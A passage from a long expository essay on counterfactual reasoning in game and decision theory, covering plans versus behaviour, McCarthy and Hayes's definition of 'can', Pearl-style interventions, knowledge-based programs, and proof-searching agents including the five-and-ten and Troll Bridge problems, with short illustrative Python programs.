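*Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games* (Battigalli and De Vito, 2021) takes nearly the opposite approach. Each player has beliefs about everyone's behaviour, including her own present move. Her beliefs about her own behaviour are her plan, and a state separately describes what she would actually do at each point. She is rational if her plan is optimal and her behaviour matches it.

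Suppose an entrant's program uses `choose()` to choose a move and `act` to carry it out. If `choose()` returns "Out" but a fault makes `act` return "In", the entrant planned to stay out but went in. Battigalli and De Vito would call the entrant irrational in that state, but the state involves no contradiction.

If a player is certain she will stay out, ordinary conditional probabilities given In are undefined, the same difficulty that evidential decision theory faced in Newcomb's problem. Battigalli and De Vito avoid it by making conditional beliefs basic. Their players have a probability distribution for every point in the game, including those they expect never to reach. The distributions must satisfy the chain rule

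*μ*(*E* | *C*) = *μ*(*E* | *D*) *μ*(*D* | *C*)

whenever *E* is part of *D* and *D* is part of *C*. If *C* is the start of the game and *D* is the event that the entrant goes in, *μ*(*D* | *C*) is zero, so both sides are zero whatever *μ*(*E* | *D*) is. The rule then leaves open what the entrant should expect after going in.

A further assumption partly fills this gap. A player's beliefs about the others must be independent of her own behaviour, so she can't change her mind about an opponent merely because she has departed from her plan. She then values an action *a*ᵢ at point *h* by

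*V*(*h*, *a*ᵢ) = Σ *P*(*a*₋ᵢ | *h*) *V*(*h*, (*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ))

where the sum runs over the others' possible actions *a*₋ᵢ at that point. What she expects to do later affects the values on the right, but the probability of her present action does not appear. She can be certain that she will stay out and still calculate that going in is worth −1.

The formula suggests a compromise with Levi, in which a player may predict her present action as long as she doesn't use the prediction to value that action. In Battigalli and De Vito's account, she makes her plan by working backwards from the end of the game, so her belief about her present move results from her deliberation.

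Separating plans from behaviour also lets other players interpret a surprising move as a slip. Battigalli and De Vito illustrate this with a game like the earlier one, in which player 1 either keeps 2 or enters a second stage. After she enters, player 2 may still think she had planned to stay out, and to choose Right if she ever reached the second stage. A model in which players always do what they plan can't represent this belief.

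Battigalli and De Vito use the term *belief in continuation consistency* for the expectation that others will follow their plans from now on, whatever they have done so far. In games with perfect information and no relevant ties, they prove that players have the backward-induction plans if they plan optimally, have this belief, and commonly believe at every point in the game that everyone does both. If the players also carry out their plans, their behaviour follows backward induction. This makes Selten's trembling-hand story explicit, though it still assumes that one slip is not evidence of another.

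Bonanno's approach gives a different result in this game. Player 1 may enter because she expects both players to choose Left, then come to expect Right from player 2 and choose Right herself. Each of her moves is rational given her beliefs when she makes it. But entering and choosing Right can never give her more than 1, and she could have kept 2. Bonanno acknowledges that one could see this as a weakness, and notes that requiring players to predict their own later moves correctly would remove it. Battigalli and De Vito exclude the case because she learns nothing new about player 2 from her own entry.

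### A program that defies its own forecast

We can say that a program knows its output in advance if some part of it has computed the answer before the program returns it. Whether this is possible depends on what the program does with the answer. Consider an entrant that does the opposite of any forecast it makes about itself:

```
def entrant():
    forecast = predict_entrant()
    if forecast == "In":
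        return "Out"
    if forecast == "Out":
        return "In"
    return choose()
```

Here `predict_entrant()` returns "In", "Out" or, if it reaches no conclusion, `None`. The entrant stays out if it returns "In" and goes in if it returns "Out", so either forecast is wrong, whatever code produced it. This is a *diagonal argument*, like the one Alan Turing used in 1936 to show that no program can decide for every program whether that program will eventually stop.

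The argument also applies if the forecast is the conclusion of a proof. Suppose the program derived "the entrant returns In" by valid steps from true premises. The conclusion would be true, but deriving it would make the program return "Out". The program therefore can't find such a proof, and some designers of proof-searching agents make use of this.

If `predict_entrant()` never makes a false forecast, it must return `None`. The entrant then calls `choose()`, which returns "Out". Anyone who reads the whole program can predict this output correctly, as long as the prediction isn't fed back into the program. But if we rewrote `predict_entrant()` to return "Out" based on the same reasoning, the entrant would go in. The program's output is determined in both cases, but `predict_entrant()` can't return a correct forecast of it.

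Most programs don't defy their forecasts, so they face no such obstacle.

| What the program does with its forecast | Which forecasts would be correct |
|---|---|
| Does the opposite | Neither |
| Does what it forecasts | Both "In" and "Out" |
| Ignores it | Only the move it would have returned anyway |

A program that does whatever it forecasts it will do resembles Joyce's agent with self-fulfilling beliefs. The original entrant ignores any forecast. It could get its output early by calling `choose()`, but that call would compare −1 with 0, so the program would have deliberated before it had the forecast.

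We could also tell the original entrant what it will choose before it makes the comparison, for example by storing yesterday's output in its memory. `choose()` would still compare −1 with 0 and return "Out", because the program doesn't use that knowledge to calculate the two values. The knowledge would do harm in a program that used material conditionals to value its moves.

Levi's thesis is therefore too strong if it applies to every deliberating program. A program doesn't have to be ignorant of its output to compare its options properly, because it can also leave that knowledge out of the calculation.

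### Does ignorance make the options real?

An action the agent has not yet ruled out is not necessarily an option, though a defender of the view might define options that way. The unlicensed entrant's `act` function, for example, returns "Out" whatever it receives. If its `choose()` function has no information about the licence, the program may classify both moves as possible, but it would stay out even if it chose to go in.

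Whether an option of this kind is open also depends on whose knowledge we consider. While the licensed entrant is still computing, going in is open from its point of view, but not from that of an observer who has read its text. The observer may want to know whether the entrant made a mistake, and he can't find out by pretending not to know what it did. With Bonanno's models, he can judge the move by the entrant's earlier beliefs, but he can't determine whether those beliefs were right about the move it rejected.

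An agent that doesn't yet know its own output can therefore consider an alternative without contradiction, but its ignorance doesn't determine what the alternative would have been worth. Suppose two entrants each face the same incumbent, whose program accommodates, and neither has computed its own output. The first has stored −1 as the value of entering, and the second has stored 1. Both can deliberate without contradiction, and both are rational by Bonanno's definition if the first stays out and the second enters. We would normally say the first entrant made a mistake, because it would have got 1 by entering. That judgement compares its actual payoff with what a different output would have earned against the same incumbent program.

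## Can an alternative action be defined by overriding the agent's output?

We can find out what a different output would have earned by disconnecting the agent and supplying the output by hand. The computer scientists McCarthy and Hayes (1969) used this idea in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* to define what a deterministic machine can do. They wanted a program to choose by comparing the results of the actions open to it, which required an exact sense of "can" in which a deterministic program has several alternatives.

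In the entry game, this means deleting the entrant and keeping everything else:

```
def rest_of_game(entrant_move):
    if entrant_move == "Out":
        return (0, 2)
    if incumbent("In") == "Fight":
        return (-1, -1)
    return (1, 1)
```

If the incumbent's program fights, `rest_of_game("In")` returns (−1, −1). This turns a counterfactual about the entrant's output into one about an input to the rest of the game. Supposing that the entrant plays In doesn't contradict the entrant's program, because we no longer run that program. It also doesn't matter whether anybody knows what the program would have returned.

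### Cutting an automaton out of a system

McCarthy and Hayes describe the world as a system of finite automata, simple machines that send one another signals. An automaton's state determines the signals it sends, and its state and the signals it receives together determine its next state. To find out what automaton *p* can do, we cut its output lines and feed in signals from outside the system. In a situation *s*, *p* can bring about a condition *π*, written can(*p*, *π*, *s*), if some sequence of signals on those lines would eventually make *π* true.

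The example has three automata, but one of them is idle, so we can start with the other two. Both begin in state 0. At each step, automaton 1 adds 1 to its state, and automaton 2 adds the signal it receives from automaton 1. That signal is 2 when automaton 1 is in state 0, and 1 otherwise.

| Time | State of automaton 1 | Signal from 1 to 2 | State of automaton 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
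| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Automaton 2 jumps from 0 to 2 and keeps rising, so it is never in state 1. But automaton 1 can put it in state 1, because if we cut the line between them and send a 1 at time 0 instead of automaton 1's 2, automaton 2 moves to state 1. The idle automaton also has a line to automaton 2, but it cannot do this, because overriding its signal could only add to the 2 that automaton 1 sends at time 0.

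On this definition, what an automaton can do depends on its place in the system and not on its own program. McCarthy and Hayes offer two ways to extend the definition to systems that receive signals from outside, and do not choose between them. In the first, *p* can achieve a result if a single sequence of signals from *p* would achieve it whatever comes in. In the second, *p* can achieve a result if some machine in its place would, so *p*'s signals may depend on what it receives. Suppose a door opens only if *p* sends back a digit it has just received from outside. No fixed digit always works, so *p* can't open the door in the first sense, but it can in the second because a machine that copied the digit would succeed. The second sense is closer to game theory, where a strategy can respond to earlier moves.

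In two later papers, *Free Will – Even for Robots* and *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, McCarthy also considers how the machine reaches its output. An agent has this simple kind of free will if it compares the consequences of alternative actions, but not if it merely reacts to its situation. A car has none, a chess program has a little, and a person has a lot. By this standard, an entrant that compares −1 with 0 has a little and one whose only line returns "Out" has none, although both can enter in the 1969 sense.

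### Where does the agent end?

What an agent can do also depends on where we cut it off from the world. McCarthy and Hayes first imagine cutting a person off at his joints. Some sequence of joint movements would carry him over a building, so on this reading he can jump over it. If we cut at the nerves that lead to his muscles, he can't, because his muscles are too weak. But he can ride a unicycle without having learned how, because the right nerve signals would keep him upright.

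McCarthy and Hayes then imagine that a person has an "organ of will" that sends decisions to the part of the brain that stores his knowledge. If we cut between the two, he can't dial the President's secret telephone number, because he doesn't know it. Even this cut doesn't explain what someone means by saying that he can't leave without saying goodbye because it would hurt a child's feelings. If we kept narrowing the definition of "can", he would eventually be able to do only what he actually does. They conclude that there is no single best place to cut.

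The same problem arises with the unlicensed entrant from the discussion of free will. Its `act` function always returns "Out". The entrant can go in if we override the output of `act`, but not if we override only the output of `choose()` before it reaches `act`.

We also have to decide what counts as a separate automaton. McCarthy and Hayes imagine a Martian who sees people in a meeting and groups all the heads into one automaton and all the bodies into another. They reply that each head interacts more closely with its own body than with the other heads, and continues to after the meeting ends. They also sketch a counting argument that few systems divide into parts that exchange only a few signals, and that a system with one such division is very unlikely to have another that is really different.

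By this standard, two copies of a program in separate buildings are two automata, since they exchange no signals. We can therefore override one copy and leave the other unchanged, which favours defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. Some decision theorists reject this result and instead override all copies of an algorithm at once.

### Interventions on equations

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the method a more general form. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox et al., 2023) summarizes his structural causal models, in which an equation gives each variable's value in terms of its direct causes and an outside influence. An intervention, written do(*Y* = *y*), sets *Y* to *y* and leaves the mechanisms behind the other variables unchanged, so the only other variables it can change are those downstream of *Y*. Cutting an automaton's output lines is an intervention on its signals.

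Pearl distinguishes three levels of question: association, intervention and counterfactual. To see how they differ, suppose half of all incumbents run a program that fights and half run one that accommodates. The entrant reads the incumbent's program and enters only if that program accommodates.

| Level | Question about the entrant | How we find the answer | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Association** | What does it get when it goes in? | Look only at the cases where it goes in | 1 |
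| **Intervention** | What would it get if we always made it go in? | Set its move to In in every case | 0 |
| **Counterfactual** | It stayed out. What would it have got by going in? | Keep only the cases where it stayed out, then set its move to In | −1 |

The first answer is 1 because the entrant goes in only when the incumbent accommodates. The second is 0 because an entrant that we always made go in would meet both kinds of incumbent and get ½(1) + ½(−1) = 0. The third is −1 because when the entrant stays out, we can infer that the incumbent fights, and overriding the entrant's move doesn't change that. We need the third answer to judge whether this entrant was right to stay out.

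An intervention resembles Lewis's small miracle, since the past stays the same and a local change produces the act. Lewis has to judge which worlds are most similar to ours, but the model's equations determine what else an intervention would change. Using interventions also leads to Lewis's answer to Ahmed's bet on the past, and anyone who rejected that answer has the same reason to reject it here.

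### Before or after the others choose

If the other agents are rational players, they may respond to an intervention. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, notes that the effect of a disruption at one firm in a supply chain depends on how the other firms adapt and whether they know about it. The structural causal games of Hammond and colleagues allow for this by making each player's decision rule a variable, which can depend on the other players' rules and on the game's payoffs and probabilities. Players can take an intervention into account if it comes before they choose their rules, but the rules stay the same if it comes afterwards.

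The table shows what happens in the entry game when we override one player's move, with the entrant's payoff first.

| Equilibrium | Override | If it comes after the rules | If it comes before the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Out, Fight) | Entrant goes in | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| (Out, Fight) | Incumbent accommodates | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| (In, Accommodate) | Entrant stays out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| (In, Accommodate) | Incumbent fights | −1, −1 | 0, 2 |

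In the first row, a late override makes the entrant enter while the incumbent's rule is still to fight. If the override comes early, the incumbent knows that it will face an entrant and chooses to accommodate. In the last row, a late override makes the incumbent fight an entrant that is already in the market. If the override comes early, the entrant foresees the fight and stays out, so the incumbent gets 2.

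If the players are programs, a late override is like a fault in a running machine, while an early override is like a change to one program that the other programmer hears about before writing her own.

The definition of Nash equilibrium uses late overrides. If it used early ones, no pair of strategies would be an equilibrium. The entrant would gain by entering at (Out, Fight), and the incumbent would gain by fighting at (In, Accommodate). An early override lets a player commit itself, which is not one of the moves in the game.

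Timing also matters when an action carries information, as in a job-market game that Fox adapts from the economist Michael Spence. A worker gains 5 from a job. Going to university lowers her payoff by 1 if she is hard-working and by 2 if she is lazy. The firm sees only her education. It gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one.

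Suppose both types are equally common, every worker goes to university, and the firm hires only graduates. This is an equilibrium, because a worker who skipped university would not be hired. Now suppose the university closes. If the firm has already fixed its rule, it hires nobody and loses 0.5 on average. If it knows about the closure when it chooses its rule, it can infer nothing from the lack of a degree, so it hires everybody and gains 0.5.

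An early intervention may leave more than one equilibrium, so Hammond and colleagues let us ask whether a claim holds in all of them. For example, a subsidy of 0.5 for entering the market would leave both equilibria of the entry game in place, since the entrant would still lose 0.5 in a fight. A subsidy of 2 would make entry worth at least 1, so the entrant would enter at every equilibrium. The answers also depend on the modeller's assumption about how players choose their rules.

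### Programs that ask what would happen

A program may need counterfactuals to decide what to do. In *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, Halpern and Moses consider a sender that has to get one bit to a receiver. Every message arrives within five rounds, so one message is enough. An obvious rule is for the sender to send the bit unless it knows the bit will eventually arrive.

No ordinary program can follow this rule. If the sender is going to send the bit, it knows the bit will arrive, so the rule forbids sending it. If the sender is never going to send the bit, the rule requires sending it. The rule appeared in a draft of a book that Halpern and Moses wrote with two colleagues, and they took several months to notice the problem.

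Under Halpern and Moses's rule, the sender should do nothing if it believes that the bit would arrive even if it sent nothing now. They use this counterfactual because, with a material conditional, the sender would break the rule whether or not it sent. Suppose the sender should do nothing if it knows that "if I do nothing now, the bit will arrive" is true. When it is about to send, the "if" part is false, so the whole conditional is true and the rule requires it not to send. If it never sends, the conditional is false and the rule requires it to send.

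To evaluate this counterfactual, we need cases in which the sender acts differently. Halpern and Moses call a complete history of one execution a *run*. If a model contains only the program's own runs, none of them departs from the program's instructions, so Halpern and Moses add all the runs that other programs could produce in the same setting.

They then define the closest of these runs as those that match the actual run up to time *m*, have the agent do *a* at *m*, and have everyone, including that agent, follow their original programs afterward. If the agents and their environment are all deterministic, exactly one run fits this description, as Stalnaker required. If messages can take different times to arrive, several may fit, as Lewis allowed.

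With these extra runs in the model, the sender no longer knows which program it is running. Halpern and Moses solve this by ranking the runs. The program's own runs have rank 0, and all other runs have higher ranks, meaning they are less plausible. An agent believes whatever is true in all the lowest-ranked runs that fit what it has observed. So the sender believes it is running its own program, and this belief is correct as long as nobody deviates.

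The ranking also affects what agents expect after a deviation. If a run's rank is the number of deviations in it, the others expect a player who has deviated once to return to its program, as with Selten's independent errors. If the rank is the number of faulty machines, a second deviation by the same machine doesn't raise the rank, so the others have no reason to expect that machine to return to its program. Halpern and Moses allow both rankings.

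### Same behaviour, different counterfactuals

Two programs can behave identically and still differ in what they would do after a deviation. Halpern and Moses give an example that looks like this in Python:

```
def by_clock(time, sent):
    return "Send" if time == 0 else "Wait"

def by_count(time, sent):
    return "Send" if sent == 0 else "Wait"
```

Here `time` is the number of rounds that have passed and `sent` is the number of messages sent so far. Both programs send the bit in the first round and then stop. But if the sender did nothing in the first round, `by_clock` would never send the bit, whereas `by_count` would send it in the next round.

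Only `by_clock` follows the counterfactual rule. With `by_count`, the bit would arrive even if the sender did nothing in the first round, so the rule requires the sender to wait, but `by_count` sends anyway. Whether a program follows the rule by sending in the first round therefore depends on its instructions for a situation that never arises.

Halpern and Moses find the same pattern on an unreliable line, where a message is sure to get through only if the sender repeats it forever. A program that sends in every round breaks the rule because it could safely skip any one message, which Halpern and Moses compare to always being able to leave the dishes for one more day. Another program sends in the first round, and after that only if it sent in the previous round. It also sends in every round, but it follows the rule because if it skipped one message, it would never send again.

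### Equilibrium as a program

The same approach can describe rational play. Halpern and Moses, in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs*, give every player one rule: use strategy *S* if you believe that you are about to use *S* and that no other strategy would give you a higher expected payoff. Independence between players is part of the definition, because the others keep their strategies in the closest run where one player switches.

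They prove that a set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if and only if the players can follow this rule while sharing prior probabilities that match the strategies and make the players' choices statistically independent. If the choices may be correlated, for example because a mediator advises the players, the rule gives correlated equilibrium instead. If the players may have different priors, the rule gives the rationalizable strategies.

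For sequential equilibrium, the players apply the rule to each move rather than to whole strategies. The shared prior gives every combination of strategies a positive probability, which may be infinitesimal (smaller than any positive real number). The theorem also requires that players never forget what they have done or learned.

In the entry game, the infinitesimal probabilities, like Selten's trembles, ensure that entry always has a nonzero probability. The rule therefore applies to the incumbent's reply and requires the incumbent to accommodate, which rules out (Out, Fight). The theorem about Nash equilibrium allows entry to have probability zero, so it doesn't restrict the reply.

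### Which mechanisms stay fixed?

Once we have a model and have decided what to override, we get a definite answer. McCarthy and Hayes say this of "if I had struck this match yesterday, it would have lit", adding that the sentence has meaning only relative to a model of the world, which has to fit many other facts. We can test part of a model of the entry game by calling `incumbent("In")`, but the choice of what to keep fixed is harder to test. Halpern and Moses acknowledge that their definitions of closeness and rank leave the user "a large number of degrees of freedom".

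Suppose the incumbent can read the entrant's code. It fights if the code outputs "Out" and accommodates if the code outputs "In". The code then affects both the entrant's action and the incumbent's reply. Suppose also that the code outputs "Out". If we override only the output, changing it to "In", the incumbent still reads the original code and fights, so the entrant gets −1. If we change the code itself to output "In", the incumbent accommodates, so the entrant gets 1. Both payoffs follow from the same equations. A programmer who is still writing the entrant's code should expect 1 from entering, but an engineer who can only change the finished program's output should expect −1.

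## How can a program reason about an output it will not return?

The programmer and the engineer are outside the entrant, so they can choose what to keep fixed. A program that compares its own possible outputs has to determine this itself. It may be able to read its own code and the code of everything around it, but it will return only one output, and it must also compute what the others would lead to.

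In 2010, Vladimir Slepnev described a program that does this by searching for mathematical proofs. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a function called `world()` calls another called `agent()` and returns a payoff. The agent can read the code of both functions, and its task is to make `world()` return as much as possible. Here is Newcomb's problem in this form, with 1 for taking only the closed box and 2 for taking both boxes:

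```
def world():
    open_box = 1000
    closed_box = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0
    if agent() == 2:
        return closed_box + open_box
    return closed_box
```

The first call to `agent()` is the predictor's simulation, and the second is the real choice.

Slepnev's agent looks for proofs, up to a maximum length, of statements of the form "if `agent()` returns A, then `world()` returns U". It then returns the A from the proved statement with the largest U. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can easily prove that returning 1 implies a payoff of 1,000,000 and that returning 2 implies a payoff of 1,000. Both follow from the text of `world()`, so the agent doesn't have to analyse its own code. It returns 1 and gets 1,000,000.

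These statements are material conditionals, so because the agent returns 1, it is also true that returning 2 implies a payoff of 5,000,000. But the agent uses only conditionals that it can prove. If it proved this one, it would return 2, because 5,000,000 would be the highest payoff it had found, and `world()` would return 1,000. The conditional would then be false, so if the proof system proves only truths, the agent never finds such a proof.

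We can conclude that the agent won't return 2, but the agent can't prove this in time to use it. If it could, it could also prove that returning 2 implies any payoff. Our argument assumes that the proof system is consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The agent can therefore compare both outputs without deriving a contradiction, even though one of them is impossible.

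Replacing the calls to `agent()` with a fixed number, much as we overrode the entrant's move, would be simpler but can go wrong if the predictor uses different code. Vladimir Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* considers a version in which the prediction comes from `agent2()`, a program that gives the same output as `agent()` but may have very different code. If we set only `agent()` to 2, the closed box stays full and the payoff is 1,001,000. An agent that can prove the two outputs are equal will instead value taking both boxes at 1,000. It works out from the code, without being told, which parts of the world depend on its choice.

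Slepnev's argument guarantees only the payoff of the action the agent takes. In an example from a comment on *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, the search finds "1 implies 5" and "2 implies 1,000". The agent then returns 2 and gets 1,000, but this does not show that it would have got 5 by returning 1.

The same comment describes a more troubling case, in which the agent relies on probabilities instead of proofs. Suppose the world pays 1,000 for returning 1 and 5 for returning 2. A faulty part of the program assigns a probability of 99 per cent to both "if the agent returns 1, it gets 1" and "if the agent returns 2, it gets 5", so the agent returns 2. Both statements are then true, the first because its condition is false. Checking whether the statements are true therefore doesn't reveal the fault, even though the agent got 5 instead of 1,000.

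### The five-and-ten problem

Proofs can undervalue an action too. *Embedded Agency* (2019) demonstrates this with an agent that can take either five dollars or ten and wants as much money as possible. In simplified Python:

```
def world():
    return agent()

def agent():
    if finds_proof("5 implies x, 10 implies y, and x > y"):
        return 5
    return 10
```

The agent takes the ten unless it can prove that the five is worth more. If it searches long enough for a proof, it finds one and takes the five.

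The explanation depends on a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to Peano arithmetic, or PA, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Arithmetic can express claims about its own proofs. As an article in Inference explains, Gödel gave every statement and every proof a code number, and found a formula that holds of two numbers exactly when the first encodes a proof of the statement encoded by the second. We write □*P* for "*P* is provable in PA". Löb's theorem is then:

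If PA proves □*P* → *P*, then PA proves *P*.

The statement □*P* → *P* means that if *P* is provable in Peano arithmetic (PA), it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only for statements *P* that it can prove anyway, although we trust PA's proofs and might expect it to prove □*P* → *P* for every *P*.

Now let *P* be "if the agent returns 5, the world returns 5, and if the agent returns 10, the world returns 0".

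1. Suppose *P* is provable. The agent's search succeeds, because 5 is more than 0, and the agent returns 5.
2. The world then returns 5, so the first half of *P* is true.
3. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't return 10.
4. So if *P* is provable, it is true. PA can carry out this reasoning from the code, so it proves □*P* → *P*.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves *P*.
6. The agent finds the proof and returns 5.

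*Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof. Every step is valid, but "10 implies 0" holds only because the agent doesn't take the ten. The agent gets the 5 stated in the proof, so Slepnev's guarantee still holds. The value assigned to the rejected action is wrong, but the agent never finds this out because it never takes that action.

Slepnev's original agent would take the ten here, because it would also find the short proof that taking the ten implies a payoff of 10, and it would pick the highest payoff. It could still fail in a more complicated world where the genuine proof was too long for its search, because spurious proofs can be short and don't get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict.

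Löb's theorem is also a problem for formal models of knowledge. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that the usual logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if agents can form certain self-referring sentences about their own knowledge. In the logic that corresponds to Aumann's partitions, for example, "if Ann knows *P*, then *P*" is a theorem for every *P*. With such sentences available, Löb's reasoning then proves every *P*, including false ones. The partition models in the earlier sections contain no such sentences, so the inconsistency does not affect their theorems. But the paper concludes that these logics are unsuitable for agents that reason about themselves, and proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

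*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses the theorem to design programs that cooperate with one another and that no opponent can exploit.

### Which payoff should the agent try first?

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) examines how search order affects the result. Its agent can ask an oracle whether a statement is provable. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

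Suppose the agent tries 0 first for the ten and 5 first for the five. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take the ten, then "10 implies 0" would be provable. The agent would record 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, so it would take the five. A proof that the agent doesn't take the ten would therefore ensure that it doesn't. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent doesn't take the ten, and the agent takes the five.

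Now suppose the first payoff the agent tries for taking the ten is 10. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take the ten, the agent would record 10 for that action and take it, which would make the proof wrong. So there is no such proof, and the agent records the correct payoff for each action. Benson-Tilsen proves that trying the highest possible payoff first for every action is the only order that guarantees the best result whatever the actual payoffs are.

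Nesov proposed a more direct repair, called the "chicken rule". Before the agent evaluates its actions, it checks whether it can prove that it won't take one of them. If it finds such a proof, it takes that action immediately, like the earlier entrant that did the opposite of its own forecast. If PA proves only truths, the agent never finds such a proof, so it never has to act on the rule.

Benson-Tilsen isn't fully satisfied with the rule, because it works by keeping the agent ignorant of what it will do. He adds that an agent able to rewrite its own code might delete the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities. The obvious version, in which the agent takes any action that has probability zero, may only ensure that every action has an infinitesimal probability.

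### Judging a program that always returns Low

These repairs protect an agent reasoning about itself, but they don't help someone evaluating another program. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a procedure that goes through the payoffs from best to worst, looks for an action that provably leads to each, and recommends the first it finds. The paper applies this procedure to a program that has three available actions, High, Med and Low, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, but always returns Low.

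We can prove that this program doesn't return Med, so we can also prove that "if it returns Med, it gets 3". The procedure recommends Med if it checks Med before High, so it gives the right answer only if it happens to check High first.

The same thing happens in the entry game. If an outside analyst can prove that the entrant stays out, the procedure recommends entering, even against an incumbent that fights. This seriously limits the procedure's use in game theory, because anyone who tests an equilibrium already knows what the players do.

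In the longer *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a program that always returns Low is an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would be one. A stricter definition of an agent wouldn't solve the analyst's problem, because if we can prove what a program returns, we can prove any claim about what would follow if it returned something else, no matter how much calculation it does first.

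### Would some uncertainty help?

*Embedded Agency* argues that an agent's uncertainty about what it will do makes the alternatives well defined but doesn't make the values it assigns them reasonable. Such uncertainty may always be warranted, because a real machine can malfunction. Suppose an agent almost always takes the path on the left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly, because a damaged agent would make other mistakes too. If it goes left for this reason, it has learned nothing about the path on the right.

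The agent could instead try each action at random from time to time, which computer scientists call exploration. This gives it real evidence about actions it would otherwise avoid, as long as it can't predict when it will explore. But an action can have different results when the agent takes it at random. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the employer can read its code. The employer won't hire it if it steals routinely, but may not foresee a theft that happens only as a rare experiment, or may excuse it as an anomaly. Exploration therefore gives the agent evidence about rare thefts, when it needs to know what would happen if it stole routinely.

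### The troll under the bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents a harder case, which he credits to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can stay where it is, which is worth 0, or cross a bridge, which is worth 10 if it crosses safely. If the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. Mathematicians generally believe that PA is consistent, so the bridge should be safe.

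The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, which protects it against the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. But it can now reason as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing gives −10.
2. Suppose the agent crosses anyway. Given its code, it must also have proved that crossing gives 10, or at least 0.
3. These results contradict each other, so PA is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
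4. So if PA proves that crossing gives −10, then crossing does give −10.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing gives −10, and the agent stays where it is.

One comment on *Troll Bridge* defends this reasoning. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing is a good idea, which here would require a proof that PA is consistent. PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, so according to the comment, the agent is right not to cross.

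Demski accepts that an agent relying on proofs can't establish that the bridge is safe, but he argues that it shouldn't be certain of an explosion either. He compares the agent to a chess player considering a move. She shouldn't assume that making the move would show she had gone mad and would play the rest of the game badly. If she did, she might avoid a good move only because it looks mad, and it would look mad only because she avoids it.

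The problem is worse for an agent that weighs risks using probabilities. Suppose it follows a version of the chicken rule, so it crosses if it assigns crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for that reason. An agent that gave an explosion a probability of 0.001 would expect 0.999(10) − 0.001(10) = 9.98 from crossing. But a similar argument from Löb's theorem makes the agent certain that crossing would give −10. It would refuse to cross even if an explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, because it thinks the explosion would be inevitable. Demski adds that one kind of learning agent may cross safely many times, then discover the argument and stop.

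Without the chicken rule, spurious proofs can make the agent reject good actions. But the rule forces the agent to consider what would happen if it acted because its own logic had failed, and a troll can exploit this.

Scott Garrabrant suggested using the length of proofs to distinguish genuine counterfactuals from spurious ones. If "I do *a*, so I get *u*" has a short proof and every proof of the opposite is much longer, we would accept *u* as the result of *a*. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent that chooses between two actions. Action 1 gives it 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise, while action 2 gives it 5. The agent takes action 1 only if it can prove that it would get 10.

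If the agent took action 1, PA would have proved that the payoff was 10, and therefore that PA was consistent. PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, so the payoff would be 0. This is a short proof that action 1 gives 0. If we limit the length of the agent's search, any proof that action 1 gives 10 has to be long, because the agent would have acted on a short one. Because the proof of 0 is shorter, Garrabrant's test assigns 0 to action 1, although we would expect 10.

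The mistake in the argument is to infer backwards from the action to the proof that must have caused it. Intervening on a causal model prevents this inference, but the counterexample's author knew of no good equivalent for logic.

### Changing the output wherever the algorithm runs

Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky independently proposed treating the output of the agent's algorithm as what varies. Soares and Fallenstein represent this with a "logical graph", which has a node for the algorithm's output and arrows from that node to every physical action the algorithm determines. To evaluate an action, we set the node to that action and follow the effects.

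In the game between two copies, both moves depend on the same node. Setting that node changes both moves, so the copies should cooperate.

In Dai's updateless decision theory, an agent uses this kind of supposition to choose the best overall policy, meaning a rule that gives an action for every possible observation. It chooses without first using its observations to rule anything out, then follows the policy. Yudkowsky and Soares later developed functional decision theory, in which the agent considers what would follow if the mathematical function behind its choice had a different output.

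Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the choice of policies with a blackmailer who can predict an agent's behaviour. He can plant a virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays him $100 million, but he will plant it only if he expects the agent to pay. Once he has planted it, causal decision theory recommends paying. Updateless decision theory recommends a policy of refusing, because the blackmailer would foresee the refusal and never plant the virus.

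The same reasoning can restore the incumbent's threat in the entry game. If the entrant can predict the incumbent's program, a policy of fighting keeps the entrant out and gives the incumbent 2, while a policy of accommodating gives it 1. The updateless incumbent therefore fights if the entrant comes in, a strategy that subgame perfection excludes because fighting at that point gives the incumbent −1 instead of 1.

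### Supposing the impossible

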